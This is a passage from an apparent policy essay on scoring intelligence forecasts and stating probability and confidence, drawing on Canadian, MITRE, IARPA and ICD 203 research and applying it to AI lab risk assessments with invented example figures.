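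Mandel and Barnes made a simple correction. They replaced each number with a more extreme one, so that 75 percent became 90 and 90 became 100, and cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other offices against copying the conversion. Changing 90 percent to 100 looks unwise even for the Canadians, because it turns a strong expectation into a certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe another scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. This rule is useful for assessments of catastrophe because a forecaster who called an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it occurs.

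### Scoring forecasts that have no numbers

Few offices record probabilities as Barnes's did, so researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, developed a way to score forecasts written in ordinary prose. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) calls the results inferred probabilities.

Several reviewers read a report and each estimate the probability it implies for an event. For example, a 2007 Estimate said that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Five reviewers put the implied probability that they would not be at 80, 85, 75, 85 and 70 percent, an average of 79. Widely differing figures would have shown that the sentence had no clear meaning. Experts who haven't seen the forecast then judge whether the event happened. One said that the forecast was false, and another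 couldn't answer because "major driver" was too vague.

The team applied the method to ten public documents. Eight came from the commercial publishers Jane's and Stratfor, and two were the declassified key judgments of Estimates on Iraq and global terrorism. The experts could determine whether 144 of the forecast events had happened. Of the 34 events that the documents had rated at about 80 percent, 28 (82 percent) happened. Of the 15 rated at about 60 percent, only 7 happened, although with so few events that could easily be bad luck. The correlation between stated certainty and how often events happened was 0.89, which is less impressive than it sounds because it compares seven group averages rather than 144 separate forecasts.

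*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) later extended the work to fourteen documents. Outsiders can use the method without the forecasters' cooperation, so anyone could apply it to an AI lab's published reports. But the first sample included only two Estimates, too few to show how accurate Estimates are in general.

### Prediction markets and tournaments

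In 2010 ODNI and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on a classified network. Participants used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in future events. For example, a share might be worth 1 point if North Korea tests a weapon and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.6 points would then imply about a 60 percent chance of a test.

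Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared a prediction market with 41 reports that groups of expert analysts had written between 2012 and 2014. They turned statements in the reports into 99 questions, posted them on the market, and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and infer probabilities. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to the outcome than those inferred from the reports.

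The readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, calculated Brier scores for all of them:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
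| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone had roughly matched the market, so the wisdom of the crowd may not explain the market's lead over the reports. Mandel thinks the readers lost accuracy when they tried to guess what a whole report implied about a narrow question. Their guesses also had a correlation of 0.52 with their own opinions. His criticism leaves the comparison unsettled and raises doubt about MITRE's earlier results, which also depended on readers' interpretations.

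Forecasting tournaments offer cleaner evidence because everyone answers the same questions with numbers. IARPA ran one from 2010 to 2015, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won it. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to stay near the top. They scored well on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and were open-minded. Participants who were trained in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasons also scored better. The project ran randomized experiments, so it could test whether training and teamwork caused the improvement, which the Canadian and MITRE studies could not do.

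Tetlock and Mellers say that the best teams' scores were similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods. They also repeat a Washington Post columnist's report that the tournament's methods had beaten the intelligence agencies' own forecasts. That would be remarkable for a programme costing $5 million a year, but the claim is second-hand, and Tetlock and Mellers were the tournament's winners.

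### Beyond a year

Evidence is much thinner for forecasts that look as far ahead as Global Trends did. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts did worst on long forecasts, often of five years or more. The best of them explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts explained 76 percent. The questions and incentives also differed, so the gap between those figures doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines with time. Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of under six months and those of up to about a year, but that doesn't mean accuracy would last for fifteen years.

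The old American reviews did not score the Estimates, but generally judged them more reliable over two or three years than over three to ten, and better on quantities, such as economic growth, than on politics. A 1972 review of the Estimates from 1967 found that broad judgments about other countries' capabilities had held up well, while predictions of specific future forces were sometimes right and sometimes far off. Global Trends also did better on populations and missile programmes than on leaders' decisions.

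Long-range forecasting is difficult partly because feedback is slow. Someone who makes fifteen-year forecasts at 35 will learn the results at 50, too late to correct much. A partial remedy is to split a long forecast into steps and score the early ones. Suppose an outcome in 2040 depends on four developments, and analysts give each an 80 percent chance if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If scoring in 2030 shows that developments these analysts rate at 80 percent happen only 60 percent of the time, and their estimates for all four steps have the same bias, readers would learn ten years before the target date that the 2040 figure should fall to 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent.

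### When a government acts on a warning

Lehner and colleagues often heard analysts say that scoring is unfair to warnings, because a warning that officials heed can look like a mistake. Reviewers had run into this problem by 1957. An Estimate had suggested that Brazil would keep moving to the left, but the country took a moderate course, partly because the United States had decided to send substantial economic aid. It is also hard to tell whether officials acted because of the forecast or would have acted anyway.

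Conditional forecasts reduce the problem. For example, an AI lab might give a 10 percent chance that criminals will use its model in a major cyberattack within a year if it adds no new safeguard, and a 2 percent chance if it adds a particular one. If it also thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it will add the safeguard, its overall forecast is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10, or 4.4 percent. If the lab adds the safeguard and no attack happens, a scorer uses the 2 percent forecast and discards the 10 percent one, so the warning doesn't count as a false alarm. The lab has to define the safeguard in advance so that it can't choose the more flattering condition afterwards.

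When a forecast of what would happen without a safeguard persuades people to adopt one, that forecast goes untested. Mandel and Barnes didn't score any of their nearly 600 conditional forecasts. Across many cases, scorers could check the "no safeguard" forecasts whenever nobody acted. But people tend to act when a danger looks greatest, so the cases left to check will be milder than average.

AI labs have an advantage over intelligence agencies here because they can test a copy of a model with the safeguard switched off, while nobody can rerun Brazil's history without American aid. The test can show whether the model could have helped criminals, which is one of the steps behind the 10 percent estimate, but it can't show whether they would have attacked.

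Forecasts of very rare disasters remain hard to score under any scheme. Suppose ten labs each put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their models at 1 percent, and ten years pass without one. If the true chance were 2 percent, the labs would still have a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting through the decade without a catastrophe. Labs therefore need to forecast less serious events that happen more often, such as a model getting past its monitoring, and have those forecasts scored.

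### Why better forecasts went unused

The classified market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only ten to twenty finished intelligence reports had cited it. The National Intelligence Council managed the market for a time but handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders did not see running a permanent system as their job.

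For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. Sixty percent described bureaucratic obstacles. Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, no office was responsible for them, and some managers feared a record of their own mistakes. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers weren't interested, and 48 percent said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent said the tools were hard to use, and only 8 percent said they were hard to understand.

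The researchers mostly found their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the percentages are a rough guide to opinion among people who knew the tools. Even some of these people doubted that precise odds were useful, and one said that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. That is probably true of many diplomatic choices, but it is a poor rule for disasters, where doubling the probability can justify spending twice as much on prevention.

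Many interviewees thought that having a senior official ask for the forecasts would solve much of the problem. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended writing probabilities into the tradecraft guidelines and running a forecasting platform from a central office such as ODNI. ODNI looks like a less promising place for the platform since its cuts.

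A RAND proposal from May 2026 would require less change. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that analysts add numerical forecasting to techniques they already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an adversary's point of view. Analysts who fear that a prediction market will replace them might accept this more readily. It would also attach probabilities to scenarios, which Global Trends did not do.

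In *Integrated strategic forecasting*, which RAND tried with the forecasting site Metaculus, experts choose the drivers that are both important and uncertain, and the project links them to questions for forecasters. One trial examined how AI would change after companies had released agents as desktop products. Scoring could settle whether experts who choose their questions this way produce more accurate assessments. RAND also has a public platform, where people made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

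### What AI assessments would need

A scheme for scoring forecasts about AI needs questions that someone can settle, specific dates, and a public record. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the first two with a forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would "likely be deposed from power soon". Assad fell in December 2024, ten years after their article, and people could disagree about whether that was soon. If the forecast had said "by 31 December 2015", it would be clear that the event didn't happen in time.

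The same treatment would work for a typical warning about AI, such as "AI agents could soon threaten critical infrastructure". This is how a government or lab might record it, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an attack by AI agents stop a power or water utility from serving customers for at least 24 hours? |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 6% if governments set no new access rules for models with strong hacking skills by 1 March 2027, 3% if they do |
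| Who decides | Two outside experts, using public reports from national cyber agencies |
| Simple comparison | The yearly rate of such attacks over the past three years |
| Reasons to revise | A successful attack on a smaller utility, or a large jump in hacking test scores |

The assessors should publish the entry before the period begins and keep the original when they revise it. They should also report how many of their forecasts nobody could settle. Otherwise, a team could protect its average score by writing vague forecasts when unsure.

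A single lab won't make enough forecasts to learn much about its accuracy quickly. If a perfectly calibrated lab gives each of twenty events an 80 percent chance, the share that happen will often be as low as 70 percent or as high as 90 percent by luck alone. With two hundred events, the share will usually be within six points of 80 percent. Labs and government institutes should therefore answer many of the same questions, which would also keep any of them from scoring better by choosing easier ones.

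Some forecasts about weapons or security flaws will be too dangerous to publish. A lab could give those to a government institute, which would score them and publish the overall scores. The Canadian office kept its probabilities out of its finished reports for years, and outside experts could still judge the outcomes.

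## How should an AI assessment state probability and confidence?

In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

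In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent wrote that the confusion inside the Board of National Estimates troubled him even more than the misunderstanding outside it. The board had been approving Estimates for five months, and its members might have agreed on the wording of every one without agreeing on what it meant. The attack on Yugoslavia never came, but that doesn't show whether the Estimate about it was wrong, because members who meant a 20 percent chance and members who meant 80 percent had made different forecasts in the same words. An AI lab that calls a risk "low" without defining "low" can create the same false agreement among its own staff.

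### Two official scales

To fix this, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that gave eleven phrases their own odds, then decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Their second table had five levels: "almost certain" for about 93 percent, "probable" for 75, "chances about even" for 50, "probably not" for 30 and "almost certainly not" for 7, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out combinations such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of having it printed in the back of every Estimate.

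ODNI now has a similar table in ICD 203. The UK government's table, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| ICD 203 terms | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
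| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst would call an event with a 42 percent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases. The British scale has no term for exactly 50 percent, and an analyst who estimates a 22 percent chance has to choose between two neighbouring terms. The American ranges meet at their edges, so two terms are correct for a 20 percent chance.

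British officials say they chose their terms and ranges to fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) argues for designing scales this way. Such a scale should reduce misreadings, but it can't remove them if readers disagree about what the terms mean.

### How readers understand the words

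Readers disagree about what probability terms mean, although group averages hide it. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which accompanied Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Mosteller and Youtz later combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different groups broadly agreed on most of them. The exception was "possible", which supports Kent's decision to treat it separately. But a report may have only one reader who matters, and that person's understanding may be far from the average.

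*Experts also interpret probability terms differently.* The 2025 study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports the percentages that 19 professional avalanche forecasters assigned to three terms. Their figures for "likely" ranged from 8 to 64 percent and averaged about 48, which is below the point where "likely" begins on either official scale. Their figures for "very likely" ranged from 28 to 90 percent.

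Some of this variation comes from the event being described. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes experiments in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the event was more common. When the researchers held frequency constant, people also read the word as a higher probability when the consequences were worse. An AI catastrophe would be both rare and severe, so its rarity would lower readers' estimates while its severity raised them, and a writer can't predict which effect will be larger.

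The official definitions haven't settled how people interpret probability terms. Barbara Mellers, whose talk appears in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018), asked superforecasters how they interpreted the ICD 203 terms, and their ranges were on average about twice as wide as the official ones.

Misread statements of probability can affect major decisions. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a poll by the forecasting company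 Good Judgment in which people put "a fair chance" at anywhere from 15 to 75 percent. The median was 60 percent, about twice the Joint Chiefs' estimate.

Stating probabilities as numbers reduces misunderstanding. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both, and checked how well their understanding matched an official scale. On all three measures of agreement, numbers alone and numbers with words did better than words alone. People who saw numbers were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones.

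Language models now also read and summarise reports. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most of the models it tested gave higher probabilities to phrases that people consider more certain. However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that a model's own estimate of whether a statement is true distorts how it interprets someone else's stated probability. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) also reports differences between models and people. If a model gives a danger a low probability, its summary of a report that calls the danger "likely" may understate the warning. Stating the probability as a percentage leaves the model less to interpret.

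### What vague wording costs in accuracy

Precise percentages are useful only if the precision carries real information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in IARPA's tournament. They calculated Brier scores for the original percentages. Then they replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the verbal band it fell in, so that every forecast from 45 to 55 percent became 50 percent, and calculated the scores again.

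| Scale | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven bands of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands, as in older Estimates | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence only | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| "We assess" or its opposite (two bands) | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Most people lost almost no accuracy by using the ICD 203 scale. Cruder habits, such as writing "we assess that" with no probability or giving a confidence level instead of a probability, reduced accuracy a lot. A lab that now uses only those phrases would therefore get most of the possible gain in accuracy by adopting the scale's seven bands.

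The figures for superforecasters look dramatic partly because their original scores were so good. If a superforecaster gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.02² = 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7 percent, the middle of the lowest equal-width band, raises the score to 0.0049, which is about twelve times worse but still excellent. The rounding matters more for decisions, since it would justify three and a half times as much spending on prevention.

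Rounding superforecasters' probabilities into seven equal bands worsened their accuracy scores by an average of 85.8 percent in the top and bottom bands but only 1.8 percent in the middle one. Forecasts of serious AI accidents mostly belong at the bottom of the scale, where rounding good forecasters' estimates loses the most information.

People can learn to make finer distinctions between probabilities. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could reliably distinguish more levels of probability, while education and skill with numbers made little difference. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels. But the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, so the study can't show that anyone could distinguish 60 from 65 percent in a forecast about AI in 2040.

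### Objections to numbers

Analysts' best-known objection to numerical probabilities is that they create false precision. The UK government says it uses words so that readers don't take its judgments as overly precise, since most of those judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook many intelligence students use, asks how a six in ten chance differs from a seven in ten chance, other than in the analyst's greater conviction. Dhami (2018) reports similar worries among Canadian analysts, who also found probabilities hard to calculate and feared that managers would use the numbers to evaluate them. For readers, that last fear is a reason to favor numbers, because they make analysts' judgments easier to check.

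In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) observe that almost every intelligence organisation that wrote rules on probability after the Iraq failure chose standard words, but argue that research supports numbers instead.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the concern that numerical probabilities create false precision by making weak evidence look solid. They studied 407 national security officials and 3,017 people online. In the first experiment, participants read about invented operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and others that the chance was 65 percent. If this concern were correct, those given the number should have been more willing to act.

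The numbers had the opposite effect. Among 199 of the officials, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online participants also became more cautious, but among the other 208 officials the overall difference in support was small enough to be due to chance. More caution isn't always better, because an official who waits for firmer evidence about a dangerous model may act too late.

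The second experiment supports the sceptics more strongly. Participants estimated the probability of 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they chose extreme figures too often. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 percent. The gap came mostly from the weakest participants, and there was no significant difference among those with above-average accuracy.

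Untrained writers choosing bad numbers are a bigger danger than readers trusting numbers too much. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the research, calls numbers ideal for stating the probability of a specific outcome but warns that people tend to be overconfident when they estimate probabilities by intuition. An AI lab should train its assessors and score their practice forecasts before it publishes their percentages.

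Rounding an estimate is a poor way to express uncertainty. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving the best estimate exactly and then saying how much it might change. Rounding errors also build up when an estimate has several steps. If a harm needs four things to go wrong and each has a 34 percent chance given the ones before, the probability of the harm is 0.34⁴, or about 1.3 percent. Rounding each step to 30 percent gives 0.8 percent, about two-fifths too low.

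Readers can also misuse a number by quoting it without its conditions. When Kent's office had to guess how a country might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that didn't yet exist, it printed a red warning across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. A newspaper can easily quote a figure for AI risk without its conditions too. The best protection is to put the most important condition in the same sentence as the number.

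Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers do the reverse. For example, "It is unlikely" sounds like a reason not to act, whereas "there is a 30 percent chance" leaves the choice to the reader. Assessors who are supposed to avoid policy advice should therefore prefer numbers.

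The study's results on credibility were mixed. Forecasters who had used numbers to give an event a low probability kept more credibility than those who had used words if the event happened, but less if it didn't. The format made no difference for high probabilities. A lab shouldn't expect numbers to make it more trusted in general, though they may help after an accident it had called unlikely.

### What a confidence level rests on

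ODNI lets analysts base their confidence in a judgment on its logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. ICD 203 doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence, but high confidence usually means there is good evidence from several sources, moderate confidence means the evidence is credible but has gaps or little corroboration, and low confidence means it is scarce, doubtful or fragmentary.

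British analysts assess confidence more explicitly, by rating the information behind the judgment, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then combine these into one rating and explain what could raise it. This method suits AI because the three ratings often differ. A lab may have excellent test results for its current model and analyse them carefully, yet still have low confidence about next year's model because the technology is changing so fast.

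A 50 percent judgment about AI can deserve as much confidence as a 50 percent judgment about a coin toss. For example, a lab might test a model on a hacking task 200 times and see 100 successes. If the lab began with no idea of the success rate, a standard formula gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), or 101/202, which is 50 percent. A second lab that sees one success in two attempts gets 2/4, also 50 percent. If each model then fails ten times in a row, the first lab's estimate falls to 101/212, or 48 percent, and the second lab's falls to 2/14, or 14 percent. Both labs were right to say 50 percent, but only the first should have had high confidence, because it based its estimate on many more attempts.

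Some combinations of probability and confidence make little sense. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, it is nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence. This is again because a probability should equal the average of its possible later values. If an analyst says 97 percent, there can be at most a 6 percent chance that new evidence will cut the figure to 50, because even if the figure rose to 100 in all other cases, the average would be 0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 100 = 97.

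This limit is less reassuring for small risks. An estimate of 1 percent can have as much as a one in ten chance of rising to 10 percent next month, if it would otherwise fall to zero. That rise of only nine percentage points would make the estimated risk ten times as great.

The university's main complaint is that agencies never agreed on what confidence levels measure. They all put the most weight on sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many of these factors also affect probability, so analysts struggle to separate it from confidence. Most products seem to default to "moderate", which gives readers little information because the rating hardly ever changes.

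Senior officials said they found it confusing when analysts combined confidence and likelihood in one sentence, so in 2013 ODNI's Robert Cardillo told analysts to separate them in the Council's products and the president's daily briefing. ODNI extended the rule to every agency in 2015, but the university found that the confusion continued.

Analysts can also obey the rule by leaving out the probability. In the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence", and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win. The key judgments used none of the standard terms for likelihood. Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or just had weaker evidence for it.

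According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 in two of its main product lines, using percentages for probability and letters for analysts' confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the experiment, but the basic design would work for AI assessments, with a sentence of reasons in place of the letter.

### When "unlikely" doesn't settle the decision

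Suppose a lab can spend $3 million on a safeguard that would prevent a harm costing $10 million. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by $10 million, so the safeguard is worth buying if that probability is above 30 percent.

The lab's analysts report that the harm is "unlikely", which means 20 to 45 percent in ICD 203. At 20 percent, the expected loss is $2 million and the safeguard costs too much. At 45 percent, the expected loss is $4.5 million and the lab should buy it. The British range for "unlikely", 25 to 35 percent, is narrower but still too wide for the lab to decide. If the analysts' real estimate is 40 percent, reporting only "unlikely" leaves out the number the lab needs.

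Kent observed in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. Assessors can avoid this by asking decision-makers beforehand which probability would change their choice, and then saying whether their estimate is above or below it. That probability also depends on how well the safeguard works. If a safeguard costs 3 units and prevents only 60 percent of a harm that would cost 10, the probability of the harm has to exceed 3 / (0.6 × 10), or 50 percent, to justify the safeguard.

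Confidence matters when the lab has time to learn more. Suppose the analysts estimate 35 percent, and a month of tests would move the estimate to 10 or 60 percent with equal chances. Buying now costs $3 million and avoids an expected loss of $3.5 million, for a gain of $0.5 million. If the lab tests first, it buys only if the estimate rises to 60 percent. It then gains $3 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.5 million. The tests are therefore worth up to $1 million, assuming the delay does no harm. If confidence were already high and the tests could only move the estimate to 33 or 37 percent, the lab would buy either way and the tests would be worth nothing.

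### Risks below 1 percent

For a catastrophe, the threshold can be far lower. If the same $3 million safeguard would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worth buying when the probability of that disaster is above 0.03 percent. ICD 203 has no term for a probability that small, because its lowest band runs from 1 to 5 percent. An analyst who puts the risk at 0.01 percent must either call it "remote", which implies a risk at least a hundred times greater, or leave it off the scale. The British scale's "remote chance" covers both 0.01 percent and 4 percent.

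The British government uses much smaller probabilities elsewhere. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risks generally enter the National Security Risk Assessment if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 (0.001 percent) chance that they will occur in the next year. The table uses an imaginary AI disaster that would kill a million people to show how different the risks covered by a single label can be.

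| Chance each year | Expected deaths each year | Chance of at least one disaster in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 50,000 | 64% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 10,000 | 18% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 0.2% |

AI assessments should replace the bottom of the probability scale with odds, such as "about 1 in 1,000 a year", and say whether those odds could be wrong by a factor of ten.

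Very low estimates need particular suspicion because the reasoning behind them may be mistaken. Suppose a lab calculates a 0.01 percent chance of disaster, but admits a 1 percent chance that its analysis has a serious flaw and that the risk is really 10 percent. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11 percent. That is eleven times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. A lab that publishes a risk of 1 in 10,000 should therefore also say how likely its own argument is to fail.

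Kent would have called some of these events "possible" and given no odds. That is honest, but an official who must decide how much to spend on prevention would find even a wide range more useful. If assessors find 0.01 percent and 1 percent equally plausible, they should publish both figures along with the average, which is about 0.5 percent. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher figure, so the higher figure mostly determines how much prevention is worth.

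### A vague judgment, rewritten

This judgment is invented, but of a familiar kind: "We assess with moderate confidence that there is a serious possibility of hostile actors stealing a frontier AI model in the near future." It puts confidence and likelihood in one sentence, repeats Kent's "serious possibility", and doesn't specify which actors, which model or what date. ODNI asks analysts to make the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clear, and this sentence leaves all three unclear.

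A full version, with invented figures, might read:

> If the company keeps its present security controls, there is a 15 percent chance (very unlikely) that a foreign government, or a group working for one, will copy the complete weights of the company's most capable model between 1 January and 31 December 2027. If the company limits outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights by 1 January, the chance is 6 percent (very unlikely). About a third of such thefts would become public by the end of 2028. Confidence in these estimates is low. They are based on two security tests from 2025 and on thefts that other technology firms are known to have suffered, so they leave out undetected thefts. They also assume that fewer than 50 employees can reach the weights. If more than 200 can, the first estimate rises to 25 percent. A new security test in April could change that estimate to anywhere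 between 8 and 30 percent.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them can run it. The new version specifies the event, the period and the safeguard that would change the outcome. It gives the confidence level and the reasons for it in a separate paragraph. It also states which assumption matters most and when to expect a revision.

The forecast needs the sentence about thefts becoming public because a successful thief may never be caught, and nobody can directly score a forecast of secret thefts. Multiplying the 15 percent and 6 percent estimates by the one-third chance that a theft becomes public gives 5 percent and 2 percent, which a scorer can check against confirmed thefts at the end of 2028.

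Limiting outgoing data cuts the risk from 15 to 6 percent, but ICD 203 calls both figures "very unlikely". An executive who saw only the words would conclude that the safeguard made no difference.

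## What would a key assumptions check find in an AI forecast?

Extending the best-known trend in AI suggests that systems will be able to do a month of software work by about September 2027. A key assumptions check finds fair support for the trend, but much weaker support for the assumption that the test tasks resemble real work. Without that assumption, the forecast date is about a year later.

### How the check works

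The technique is one of twelve in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a short training manual. A key assumption is something analysts have accepted as true and built a judgment on, often without noticing. The check has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it would hold under all conditions.
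4. Cut the list to the premises the judgment really needs, and note what information would overturn each one.

According to the web guide *Key Assumptions Check*, Beebe and Pherson's 2015 textbook also sorts the premises into those that are solid, those that hold with caveats, and those that have no real support. The unsupported premises are the key uncertainties, so the team investigates them first.

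The primer's example is the hunt for the sniper who killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. The early theory was that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Another online guide, also called *Key Assumptions Check*, tests each premise of this theory separately. For instance, a credible witness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 white vans. The killer was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. He had served in the Army, so the premise about military training was true, though it was one of the weaker ones. A premise with little support can be right, but investigators shouldn't use it to rule out suspects.

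Assumption-based planning, a similar technique that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, starts from a plan instead of a judgment. Planners look for premises that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (they could fail while the plan is in use). They then choose signposts to watch, act to make those premises less likely to fail, and prepare in case they fail anyway. An AI lab makes plans as well as forecasts, so it has to take all three steps, while an intelligence analyst can stop after choosing signposts.

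### The untested premise about Iraq

The October 2002 Estimate judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme in about December 1998, when UN inspectors left, and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. But Saddam Hussein had halted the programme and ordered the destruction of his weapons stockpiles in 1991. The analysts were partly right about his aims, since he wanted to be able to start again once sanctions ended, but they wrongly assumed that he had already acted on them.

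Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they probably weren't, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets. Yet the department agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. When analysts reject the main piece of evidence but keep the conclusion, they are probably relying on a premise they haven't examined.

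That premise had an understandable history. In an essay hosted by Brookings (2016), former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack recalls that his colleagues had once thought Iraq was much further from a bomb than it was. Inspectors discovered how close it had been after the 1991 Gulf War. By the late 1990s the intelligence agencies had persuaded Pollack and the rest of the Clinton administration that Iraq was only years away from a weapon, and in 2002 he published a book arguing for an invasion.

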